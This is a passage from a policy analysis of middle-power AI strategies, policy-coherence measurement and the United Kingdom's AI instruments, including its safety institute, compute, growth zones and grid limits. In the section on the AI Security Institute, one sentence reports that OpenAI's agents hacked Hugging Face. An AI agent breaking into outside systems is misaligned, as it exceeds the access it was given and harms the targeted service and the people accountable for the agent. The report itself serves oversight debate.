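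Chatham House gives Japan as its example of a country that mixes suppliers. Japan uses American chips and clouds, domestic telecoms companies and its own Japanese-language models for government. Mixing suppliers works under more forecasts than aligning with one power does, but it requires experts who can make the different systems work together. It may also arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once. The country can still become dependent on one supplier again, because each system that uses that supplier's data format makes it a little harder to leave.

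### Cooperating to preserve choice

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build some capacity together without trying to match the leaders. They would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and compute, and keep national control over applications. Brookings calls this "modular sovereignty". The strategy concentrates on industrial AI, where American companies are less established than in chatbots. China is already strong there and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the partners would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology.

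A possible starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that aims to build models for robots and other machines. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American hardware.

Brookings puts the cost of the joint project at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It wants governments to make up part of the difference by becoming customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Moving 1% of that to the project would create €20 billion in annual demand, twice the public money available for the EU's AI gigafactories. Airbus had firm orders from its first customers, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

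The plan assumes industrial AI will stay open to newcomers for several years. Noetra expects its first general model around 2028 and one for robotics around 2030. If American or Chinese systems are running most European and Japanese factories by then, the plan will have failed, and the partners will own machines and models that few customers want. The plan also assumes the US government will tolerate the project. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department tells members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, not to join "duplicative" initiatives with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

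### Putting adoption first

Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to concentrate on adapting their economies and governments to frontier AI, since they can't win the race to build it. They wrote their paper, *The Race Worth Winning*, for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute reach a similar conclusion, and suggest that governments combine their countries' demand so that suppliers take them seriously. Song and colleagues also think a state cannot maximise control, capability and policy coherence at once, and they would accept less control in return for better AI.

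Neither paper treats adoption as a substitute for access. Song and colleagues put access to frontier models first on their list of measures, and Leicht and Ball leave open what kind of agreement could guarantee it. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary reposted by the British government news service Wired-Gov, however, says that models near the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including in manufacturing and health care. A country can put adoption first without worrying much about who supplies the model only if that is true.

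The premise would be wrong if companies using cheaper models steadily lost business to competitors using the best ones. The harm from the mistake would depend on what the country had adopted. A hospital that relied on one American model would face a disruptive switch if it lost access, while a hospital that used an interchangeable open-weight model would get worse results.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, cites electricity as a reason for governments not to panic. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably because factories had to change how they worked. The essay therefore recommends open models, careful public purchasing and strong competition policy, and describes the idea of an AI race as harmful to middle powers. But its argument is about how fast people adopt a technology, while Carnegie's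 scenarios are about how fast the technology improves. Slow adoption elsewhere would give a country more time even if frontier models improved quickly, except in areas such as cybersecurity, where an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release.

### Building independent capacity

The most ambitious proposal is a frontier model that several middle powers own together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, proposes that they pool specialised data, share the first and most expensive stage of training, and then rely on research that doesn't require matching American scale. It also identifies a potential market for AI reliable enough for high-value industries to trust. But American companies can also adopt a successful new method and run it on far more chips.

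In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, Leicht estimated that a truly competitive joint model would cost about $500 billion over four years. He thinks such a model is the only complete protection if the frontier matters as much as he fears, but doubts any finance ministry would pay for it. The estimate is more than 100 times South Korea's planned frontier budget.

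In this forecast, a large premium makes an independent model valuable, but fast progress makes it very hard to build one that stays competitive. The proposal therefore suits Tiered Access better than Chokepoint World, even though people usually propose it because they fear Chokepoint World. A coalition could test the strategy at its first deadline. If its model were further behind the frontier than the free alternatives, the strategy would have failed.

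Leicht thinks the worst outcome is a project that fails slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on a national developer tend to wait another year before admitting that it won't catch up. Meanwhile they may push public bodies and companies to use its inferior products.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They rate three strategies for an imaginary middle power from 0 to 10. The country can trade inputs for frontier access, adopt cheap open-weight models as widely as possible, or hedge by using interchangeable models, signing a smaller access deal and paying for enough domestic chips to run a fallback.

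| Strategy | Adopt for Advantage (slow, small premium) | Transform or Die (fast, small premium) | Tiered Access (slow, large premium) | Chokepoint World (fast, large premium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade for access | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Adopt cheap models | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedge | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The hedge is not the best strategy in any single scenario. The next table compares the strategies under uncertainty by multiplying each score by the probability of its scenario and adding up the results for each strategy. It does this for three forecasts, with the probabilities in the same order as the scenarios above.

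| Forecast | Probabilities | Trade for access | Adopt cheap models | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small premium likely | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 5.2 | **7.3** | 6.8 |
| No idea | 25% each | 6.25 | 5.5 | **6.5** |
| Large premium likely | 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | **7.3** | 3.7 | 6.2 |

If fast and slow progress are equally likely whether or not the premium is large, the best strategy depends only on the probability of a large premium. Adopting cheap models is best when that probability is below 30%, the hedge is best between 30% and about 56%, and trading for access is best above that.

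The hedge can have the highest average score only if its overhead is small. If it scored 0.7 points lower in every scenario, it would not have the highest average at any probability of a large premium. A cautious government might still choose it, because its worst score would be 5.3, against 4 for trading and 1 for cheap models. Ministers who want the best average result and ministers who want to avoid disaster can therefore disagree about the strategy even if they agree on every number in the table.

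Some measures help whichever strategy a government chooses. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists six that it considers urgent across different AI futures, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. A state needs these experts to negotiate an access deal, choose an open-weight model or notice that a forecast has gone wrong.

### Which scenario the 2026 evidence favours

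Frontier AI has improved quickly, with performance on a simulated cyberattack rising nearly sixfold in 18 months. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that if performance keeps improving predictably with more compute and data, AI that surpasses humans in every field could arrive within three to five years. Segal adds that this is not certain and that some researchers are more sceptical. They disagree about how long the fast progress will last. Over the period a government can plan for now, the two slow scenarios look less likely.

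The size of the premium depends on the task. On the broad Artificial Analysis index, a Chinese open-weight model was not far behind the leading American model in February, and many users doing routine work would barely notice the difference. Brookings thinks that cheap Chinese models of this quality weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

The gap was much wider in cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models in tests by the British and American institutes. So in 2026, ordinary office work looked like Transform or Die, while cybersecurity looked more like Chokepoint World. A country could reasonably adopt cheap models for most of its public services and negotiate hard to get frontier access for the agency that protects its networks. This would cost much less than buying frontier access for everyone.

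The main dispute is whether the lag will grow. In the June interview, Leicht estimated it at about four months and expected it to increase, because developers of cheaper models learn by studying the best ones, which companies and governments increasingly keep hidden. Chinese developers might also stop releasing their weights once foreign customers depend on their models. Caffarra expects open-weight models to remain a real alternative, and companies in Europe and the United States have begun adopting them widely.

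Restrictions can also create a premium where the technology alone would not. A foreign hospital gets no benefit from a better model if Washington withholds it. But public benchmarks would not show a premium that exists only for people outside the United States, so a government has to track both how good the best models are and which of them it is allowed to use.

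## What policy coherence means and how it has been measured

Policy coherence is the degree to which a state's goals, instruments and practice support one another. A government can choose the right forecast and still have policies that undermine one another. For example, it might pay for access to American frontier models while its privacy regulator forbids hospitals to send patient data to American companies. Coherence concerns the policies of a single state, unlike convergence, which compares states.

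Most research on policy coherence deals with the environment, climate and development aid. Righettini and Lizzi, in *How scholars break down "policy coherence"*, found 328 journal articles on the subject from 2000 to 2019. They describe coherence as elusive and hard to measure, because researchers use the term for the fit between goals, between instruments, between policy areas and between stages of policymaking. A score for the coherence of a country's AI policy therefore means little unless its author explains which of these it covers.

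### Goals, instruments and practice

*Understanding Policy Coherence* (Nilsson, Zamparutti and colleagues, 2012) defines coherence as a quality of policy that "systematically reduces conflicts and promotes synergies between and within different policy areas" in pursuit of jointly agreed objectives. This is one of the most widely accepted definitions.

Researchers apply this idea more or less strictly. In *Understanding coherence between policy spheres*, Lenschow, Bocquillon and Carafa call policies minimally coherent if they don't contradict one another and highly coherent if they reinforce one another. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, and its open language model, Apertus, meet the stricter standard, at least with each other, because Alps supplied the computing time to train Apertus and can now run it. The Netherlands' chip industry and its Dutch-language model probably meet only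 the minimal standard, since neither hinders the other but neither helps much. A state that does very little can easily meet the minimal standard, because with one goal and one instrument it has almost nothing that could conflict.

The political scientists Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner, whose work also gave Faveri and Bhasin the idea of "divergence-within-convergence", name three kinds of fit between policy goals and instruments. Goals are coherent if a state can sensibly pursue them together, instruments are consistent if they strengthen one another, and goals and instruments are congruent if they work in the same direction.

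The policy instruments in Canada's compute strategy are consistent with each other. The government helps build data centres, and it brings them customers by giving firms a larger cloud subsidy if they buy domestically. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer suits the goal of giving companies compute, but it could not also serve as an emergency backup for hospitals while its time is reserved for paying customers.

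Nilsson and colleagues turned their definition into a method with three steps:

1. **Inventory.** The analyst lists the government's objectives in the policy areas concerned.
2. **Screening matrix.** The analyst puts the objectives along the side and the top of a table and marks where one helps or hinders another. Most pairs need no further work.
3. **Close study.** The analyst examines the few most important interactions in detail, including the instruments involved and what officials do with them.

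Nilsson and colleagues tried this by comparing EU policies for renewable energy and regional development with policies on habitats, water and other environmental matters. The objectives were often compatible, but the instruments, and especially the way officials carried them out, raised concerns about conflict in all three examples. If AI policy follows the same pattern, comparing published strategies will make most countries look more coherent than they are.

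### A scale from cancelling to indivisible

In *Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals*, Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck (2016) proposed a seven-point scale for rating how serious a conflict between two goals is, instead of only marking that the goals conflict. They designed it for the United Nations' 17 development goals, but analysts can also apply it to individual policies and actions.

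| Score | Name | Effect of one goal on another | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | The two are inseparable | Ending discrimination against women, and women's equal chance to lead |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Directly helps | Electricity supply and irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates useful conditions | Electric light at home, which lets children study at night |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect | Education for all and ocean conservation |
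| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options | Climate action and the choice of energy sources |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes | Higher consumption and less waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Makes the other impossible | Full protection of a nature reserve and public access to it |

Suppose a government has three goals for AI: openness to foreign investment, domestic control of compute, and low energy prices. Each goal can affect the other two, so there are six effects to score. The invented scores below compare two versions of domestic control. In the strict version, domestic companies must own every AI data centre in the country. In the limited version, the state wants only a small system of its own for essential services.

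| Effect | Strict control | Limited control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness on control | −3 | −1 | Foreign ownership defeats the strict goal; under the limited one, foreign firms merely compete for engineers |
| Control on openness | −3 | −1 | The strict rule shuts out foreign owners; the limited one reserves a few public contracts |
| Low prices on openness | +2 | +2 | Cheap power attracts foreign data centres |
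| Low prices on control | +2 | +2 | Cheap power lowers the running costs of domestic machines |
| Openness on low prices | +1 | +1 | Foreign investors help pay for new power stations |
| Control on low prices | +1 | 0 | The state can make domestic data centres use less power at peak times; a small system has little effect |
| **Average** | **0** | **+0.5** | |

The strict version averages 0, which on this scale means that the goals have no significant effect on one another, even though the government cannot have both openness and strict control. The positive scores don't make up for that conflict, because cheap electricity doesn't help an investor who is not allowed to own a data centre. Replacing an impossible combination with a workable one raises the average by only half a point.

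Longer lists of goals make the problem worse. With *n* goals there are *n*(*n* − 1) effects to score, which is six for three goals and 90 for ten. Changing two of those 90 scores from 0 to −3 lowers the average by less than 0.07. The scores are also ranks rather than quantities, so a +3 does not necessarily offset a −3. An analyst should therefore report the most negative scores separately and explain each one.

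Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck advise users to also consider whether each effect is reversible, whether it runs in both directions, how strong it is and how certain it is. Reversibility matters a lot in AI policy. Electricity prices may fall again once new power stations open, but a government that lets a foreign buyer take over its only large cloud company may never have another one.

Scores also vary from country to country. Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck point out that bioenergy markets have strengthened farming and forestry in the Nordic region, although bioenergy crops are usually thought to compete with food for land. Similarly, foreign data centres might help pay for new power stations in one country but push up prices in another whose grid is already full. If the effect of openness on low prices were −2 instead of +1, the limited version in the table would average 0, as the impossible version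 originally did.

### A coherent policy can still be wrong

Coherence is easy to confuse with success. Faus Onbagi and Dombrowsky (2026), in *Constructing policy (in)coherence in Germany's energy transition*, criticise researchers for treating coherence as something that a policy either has or lacks, that anyone can easily observe, and that always does good. A government could give its AI testing institute clear goals, legal powers and plenty of money, and the institute might still miss a dangerous capability because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

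Coherence is also different from ambition. A government whose only goal is to teach civil servants to use chatbots can achieve it without any conflict, but may achieve less than one that wants a frontier model, cheap electricity and independence from American suppliers, even though those goals will almost certainly conflict.

A state can also pursue a mistaken aim coherently. For example, ministers who expect a very large frontier premium might trade data-centre sites for access to American models, train companies to use them and change procurement rules to match. These policies support one another, but if open-weight models then catch up, that could make the mistake harder to correct, because changing one policy would disrupt the rest.

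Whether a policy is judged coherent also depends on how the government defines the problem. Lenschow and colleagues add problem definition to the levels an analyst should examine, citing research on carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide from power stations out of the air. In the 1990s the EU linked energy policy to a wide range of environmental problems, including water pollution and the loss of wildlife. Later it concentrated on climate change, and carbon capture went from a marginal part of policy to a central one. The technology suited the narrower definition well, but arguably at the expense of the broader environmental aims.

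AI policy has the same difficulty. A long contract with an American developer is part of a coherent answer if the problem is that domestic companies lack the best models, but it makes matters worse if the problem is that Washington could cut the country off. An analyst who doesn't state which problem the government is trying to solve can judge the same contract coherent or incoherent.

### The political case for vagueness

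Some political scientists doubt that governments should try very hard to be coherent. Cairney (2025), in *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)*, reviewed 705 texts and combined the demands that advocates of coherence make into a list that no real government could fully meet: high and lasting attention to an agreed problem, good evidence, consensus among everyone involved, instruments that support one another, enough resources and agreed measures of success.

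The demands also conflict. Some advocates want a strong central government that imposes one strategy, while others want local bodies to be free to shape their own. An index that gave points for both would combine rival ideas of good government in one score. Cairney also points out that separate departments are useful because they build specialist knowledge and trust.

Jordan and Halpin (2006), in *The Political Costs of Policy Coherence*, found some of these limits in Scotland. The Scottish Executive presented a unified rural policy, but agriculture remained a distinct sector and groups had separate, often conflicting aims. They ask whether making policy more coherent in one area makes it less coherent elsewhere, and they defend bargaining and gradual change as an alternative to sweeping integration.

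Vagueness can hold an AI coalition together in the same way. A finance ministry that wants foreign data centres and a defence ministry that wants domestic control can both support "sovereign AI" as long as nobody defines it. A precise definition might break up the coalition before it buys any chips. Overlap can also be useful, even when it looks wasteful. A state that pays for both a domestic model and access to an American one has a fallback if it loses that access.

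These are good arguments against demanding perfect coherence, but weaker arguments against looking for conflicts. Nilsson and Weitz (2019), in *Governing Trade-Offs and Building Coherence in Policy-Making for the 2030 Agenda*, say that governments avoid admitting to trade-offs in most official policy for political reasons, even though managing them is much of what politicians do. They recommend that departments map their conflicts together before negotiating. They would keep the departments separate, and they call breaking down silos a dangerous strategy because coherent policy needs specialists. They also accept that coherent policies can be hard to sell to voters, since the benefits often arrive after the next election.

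A government can therefore leave a known conflict unresolved until events force a choice. Ministers can leave "sovereign" undefined while they consult, but signing a 20-year deal with a foreign data-centre operator would settle much of what the word means. A cut-off like the one in June 2026 would give them only hours to decide which services to prioritise.

A government that wants to keep its options open also needs a plan. Overlapping programmes are a hedge if the government can name the forecast they protect against, what they cost and what would make it stop funding one of them. If two ministries fund rival models because neither will give up its budget, they have failed to choose. A published strategy might describe both situations in the same words.

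### Readiness indices

The best-known country rankings measure something much broader than coherence. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses 195 countries on 69 indicators. Its six pillars include governance, infrastructure and the public sector's use of AI. The pillar closest to coherence is Policy Capacity, which the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais describes as the extent to which a government can design and carry out effective AI policies in line with a clear national vision.

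Egypt scored a perfect 100 on Policy Capacity, as did the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. But Egypt ranked only 51st overall, with 57.5 points. The overall rank also depends on factors such as infrastructure, so a country with well-matched policies can rank low because it is poor. A perfect Policy Capacity score doesn't establish coherence either, because a government can have a clear vision and capable officials and still pursue conflicting goals.

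Egypt also rose 14 places in a year while gaining only 1.9 points, but Oxford Insights changed its method that year, so the rise may have little to do with policy. UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that the overall score in an older edition was the simple average of three pillars, so a high score on one pillar could make up for a low score on another, much as cheap energy made up for an impossible rule in the example above.

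The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is a similar measure. It assesses 174 countries as of 2023 in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight institutions, and some are from surveys of people's perceptions. NDTV reported that Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77, while China came 31st with 0.63.

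China's rank makes sense only because the index measures readiness to adopt AI, not the ability to build it. This also explains why Denmark scores high even though none of the cloud providers in the 2023 census had a region there. A country can be ready to use AI while depending entirely on foreign models and data centres, and the index would not show whether this dependence conflicts with its other goals.

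High-income countries dominate the top of the IMF's index. World Bank researchers have tried to adjust for this by comparing each country's score with what its economic structure would predict. This shows more fairly which countries do well for their economic structure, but it doesn't compare a country's policies with one another.

### Clingendael's diagrams

Clingendael scores the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore on four axes: AI safety and auditing research; responsibility, data privacy and sovereignty; promoting investment; and international consensus-seeking. Each country has its own diagram, where lines joining its scores form a four-sided shape that shows where it concentrates its efforts.

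The researchers based the scores on their own country studies, further desk research, and meetings with experts and national representatives. They give no rule for turning this evidence into a score, so another team could reasonably arrive at different scores. They also warn that most of the policies are too new to evaluate properly. They wanted to give the Dutch government ideas for its AI diplomacy, and rough scores may be good enough for that.

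A large shape means that a country does a lot in all four areas, but not that its efforts fit together. A government that tried to attract foreign cloud companies while running an active sovereignty programme could score high on both axes, and the diagram would not show the tension between them. A small shape can reflect a deliberate choice, especially for a country with limited resources.

Clingendael's written analysis is more useful for judging coherence. It says that working closely with large American technology companies brings Britain investment but puts control over data at risk. It also says that France balances several policy areas evenly, though responsibility for them is spread across existing bodies.

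### Azin and Zandhessami's alignment maps

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, by Mohammad Hossein Azin and Hessam Zandhessami, comes closest to measuring coherence because it scores the links between parts of a policy. Two coders read each country's strategy and related documents, looking for 12 kinds of objective, ten kinds of instrument and eight methods of anticipating the future, such as expert panels. They then scored every possible link between an objective and an instrument, an objective and a method, or a method and an instrument, giving each country up to 296 scores.

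A link scores 0 if either part is missing, 1 if both appear without a meaningful connection, 2 if the documents imply a connection, and 3 if they explain how the two parts work together. Finland scored highest overall, and Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany also did well. The strongest link was between economic competitiveness and research funding, which 85% of the strategies connected explicitly.

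The scale has no negative numbers, so it can't record a conflict. If a strategy explained in detail how foreign-owned data centres would strengthen domestic control, the coders could give that link a 3, even if an expert using Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck's scale would give it −2. Clear drafting raises a strategy's score, but ambition doesn't raise it much, since Canada scored well here although Denford and colleagues had rated its plan low on all six aspects they studied.

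The unclear sample size is a more basic problem. Azin and Zandhessami give it only as "15-20" strategies, although their table lists 20. In a sample of 20, each strategy counts for 5%, so 17 strategies would produce the 85% they report for one strong link, but no number of strategies would produce the 78%, 72% and 68% they report for others. No other sample size from 15 to 20 gives all four figures. Each percentage may have a different denominator, but the paper doesn't provide them.

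The findings on ethics are also hard to reconcile. Azin and Zandhessami list the link between ethical goals and regulation as one of the strongest, at 68%, but they also describe ethical goals without matching instruments as the most common misalignment. Both could be true if the strategies split sharply into two groups, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

The strategies in the table date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before several of these governments published new plans, so the country scores are weak evidence about current policy. The method could still be useful if the sample were published, newer documents were included, and conflicts received negative scores.

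## Assessing a state step by step, with the United Kingdom and Singapore as cases

The six-step procedure below is designed to find the conflicts that readiness indices, Clingendael's diagrams and alignment maps leave out. It is an original synthesis that borrows the seven-point scale of Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck, and nobody has yet tested it on many countries.

1. **List the official goals.** Use the current government's documents and speeches, and note where ministers define the same goal differently.
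2. **Identify the forecast behind the goals.** Work out how fast the government expects AI to improve and how large a frontier premium it expects. If no document gives a forecast, infer one from deadlines and budgets.
3. **List the instruments.** Record the money, the legal force and the responsible body for each.
4. **Score how each instrument affects each goal,** from +3 (indivisible) to −3 (cancelling).
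5. **Compare promises with delivery.** Rely on auditors, parliaments and users where possible, and check dates as well as amounts.
6. **Test the whole policy against three shocks:** six months without foreign frontier models, two years without new chips, and AI progress that arrives three years early.

The result is a list of every case where an instrument scores −2 or lower on a goal and no hedge covers the conflict, where no instrument is capable of achieving a goal, or where the state could not cope with one of the shocks. A list is less convenient than a mark out of 100, but an average could hide a serious conflict.

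### Telling a hedge from a contradiction

Two policies that work toward different outcomes may be a sensible precaution. They are a hedge if the arrangement is deliberate, costed and usable in time. If it fails any of these tests, the policies are a contradiction if one makes the other less likely to succeed, and duplication if neither does.

| Test | Evidence for a hedge | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
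| Deliberate | A document from before the shock names the forecast that could be wrong and what would end the measure | Ministers first describe it as a precaution after something goes wrong |
| Costed | A budget covers staff, power and replacement as well as purchase | There is only a headline sum, or the money comes from another programme without anyone admitting it |
| Usable in time | In a drill, staff switch over faster than the service can afford to be down | Other users have booked the machines, or the necessary law is still a draft |

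Suppose a hospital can manage for four hours without its AI system for sorting scans, but a drill shows that staff need two days to switch to a stored model. The stored model would be a hedge if the supplier had to give a week's notice before cutting off access, but it is not a hedge against a sudden cut-off.

### What the British government wants and expects

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and took over most of his predecessor's AI policy. Safety has since become more prominent. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

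The UK government also wants "sovereign capability", a goal it inherited. Its *UK Compute Roadmap*, from July 2025, treats compute as critical to that capability. Four months later, its *Delivering AI Growth Zones* promised the ability to act independently "where it matters most", but did not settle which areas those are.

Ministers have used the term "sovereign capability" in different ways. In a March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP quoted the technology secretary as saying that it meant having what Britain needs to become "a global leader in AI". The digital minister, Ian Murray, had talked about building domestic capabilities and supply chains. These definitions lead to different budgets. Britain might lead the world in some fields by working closely with Google DeepMind in London, but a domestic supply chain would have to work without DeepMind's American owner.

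The last two goals on the government's list are economic growth from AI and affordable, clean electricity. The electricity goal belongs to energy policy, but AI policy has to fit in with it, and the first heading in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) is about lower electricity bills.

The forecast is harder to find, because ministers talk about AI's importance without saying how fast they expect it to improve. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd telling the House of Lords in January 2026 that advanced AI had "transformative potential", a phrase that fits almost any timetable. By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was warning that failures could become far more serious as AI systems act more autonomously, which suggests he expects fast progress.

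The compute schedule suggests a slower forecast, since the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh is due in 2028 and the main public target is set for 2030. The growth-zone plan also expected Britain to meet some of its needs offshore, with help from the United States, the EU and other allies. Seven months later, the United States cut its allies off from two frontier models. British policy therefore seems to rest on two different forecasts. The assessment below uses the faster one, which includes a large premium in cybersecurity, because it matches the government's latest statements.

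### Britain's instruments

"Not established" again means that the evidence is incomplete.

| Instrument | Money | Legal force | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, as reported in 2025 | None over developers | The institute, within government |
| Public compute | Up to £2 billion, including up to £750 million for Edinburgh | Funding and access rules | Research funding bodies and universities |
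| Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Power to invest and buy | Central government |
| AI growth zones | Mostly private; £68 billion pledged for AI since January 2025 | Planning rules; voluntary covenant | Shared between central and local government |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not established | Binding if Parliament passes it | Ministers and existing regulators |
| G20 presidency and Paris Call | Not established | Political commitments only | Prime minister and diplomats |

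The £68 billion figure comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It is more than 130 times the Sovereign AI Unit's budget, but it consists of company pledges, which are much weaker than money in a public account. The government also has £100 million for research on new AI hardware and another £100 million to buy chips for public data centres, according to Particle News' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*. The first phase of public compute cost £46,000 a chip. At that price, the £100 million for chips would buy about 2,200, a third of the number in Isambard-AI and Dawn combined.

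Responsibility for AI has moved closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that Burnham had set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* reports that Vallance answers directly to Burnham. It also notes that the growth zones fall between this central team and Burnham's policy of giving the regions more control over their economies. A mayor may want a zone to provide local jobs, while the taskforce may care more about how soon the chips are running.

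### How the instruments affect the goals

These scores describe the instruments as they stood in late 2026.

| Instrument | Human control of AI | Sovereign capability | Growth | Affordable, clean power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Public compute | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Sovereign AI Unit | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| AI growth zones | 0 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
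| G20 presidency and Paris Call | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The institute scores +2 on human control because its testers find faults that developers then fix. It scores +1 on sovereign capability because people who can test an American model can also judge whether an open-weight one is a safe replacement. Most of the zeros are easy to assign. Only the growth zones have negative scores, and they bring in most of the money.

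A table like this cannot show which policies are missing. Britain has no law on frontier models, and a missing law would score 0 on everything. The list of instruments does show this gap, because none of the instruments aimed at human control yet has legal force over developers.

### Expert testers without a law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs published on 18 November, praises the AI Security Institute's expertise but lists ten gaps around it. Among other things, Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and no power to demand access to a model or halt a release.

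The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government testers disagree. If the institute found that a new model gave useful help with a biological weapon and the developer thought the risk acceptable, officials could warn ministers, argue with the company or publish the findings, but they could not delay the release.

The case for staying voluntary is that developers cooperate because they trust the institute and want its help, and a threat of fines could make them more guarded. The committee also acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could keep a dangerous service off the British market, but it couldn't stop these firms from training the model. The EU, however, has legislated despite facing the same limits.

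Parliament has pressed the government on this since the summer. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted him as promising to legislate "wherever necessary". The government said it would consider using the cyber bill to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. But that bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so a reporting duty added to it might apply to a hospital that uses a model but not to the company that trained it.

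Waiting to legislate could be a hedge against passing a law that is soon out of date, but only if ministers said what would end the wait and had a bill ready to introduce. They don't seem to have done either, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Human control therefore goes on the list of open problems, because it is a goal without an adequate policy instrument.

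### Sovereign capability with American suppliers

The British government has responded to dependence on American firms by seeking leverage. It argues that Britain can have sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology, as long as it has something its partners need. The House of Commons science committee doubts that this is enough. In its July report, the committee cited the June suspension as evidence that Britain can't rely on allies, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

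Testing expertise is among the best things Britain has to offer, but it did not keep British users connected during the suspension, which was in that respect a fair test of the country's leverage. Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) records Onwurah telling the Commons that the ban proved there was a "kill switch". The government has a framework for deciding which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with partners and which it should buy access to, but her committee found that officials apply it at too high a level to guide decisions.

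British spending shows why a clearer rule would help. The Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, according to the Bennett School (2026). Isomorphic uses AI to design drugs in London, but it was founded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The investment makes sense if the aim is growth in a field where Britain is strong, but it does much less to make Britain independent of American companies.

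Who staffs public bodies is a related problem. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, the public research agency responsible for the £100 million hardware programme, and has also taken a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards there were. Someone with both roles might help Britain negotiate access, but could also learn things through ARIA of commercial value to Anthropic.

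Working with other middle powers could become a hedge. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, notes that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and recommends that Britain help them do it. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) had already proposed "coalitions of the willing" as an overarching goal, including during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. For a hospital or a ministry, though, a coalition is a hedge only if it provides something usable in a cut-off, such as reserved chips or a contract for a partner's model, and the Paris Call provides neither.

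The G20 plan also creates a conflict. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Britain would be helping other countries depend less on Washington while asking Washington for support. Diplomats routinely manage such conflicts, so this one doesn't go on the list, but it is a reason to score the diplomacy no higher than +1.

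### Data centres and electricity

*Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts Britain's data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts (GW). The government thinks the country will need around 6 GW by 2030. Each of the five growth zones is meant to support more than 500 megawatts (MW). If developers added 500 MW in each by 2030, total capacity would be 4.5 GW, and the remaining 1.5 GW would have to come from larger zones or other sites.

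The grid is the main obstacle. Developers routinely wait eight to ten years for a connection, especially around London, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’*, so a project that joined an ordinary queue today would get power in the mid-2030s. Growth zones and other "strategic" projects can connect sooner. Clark and colleagues also cite a finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

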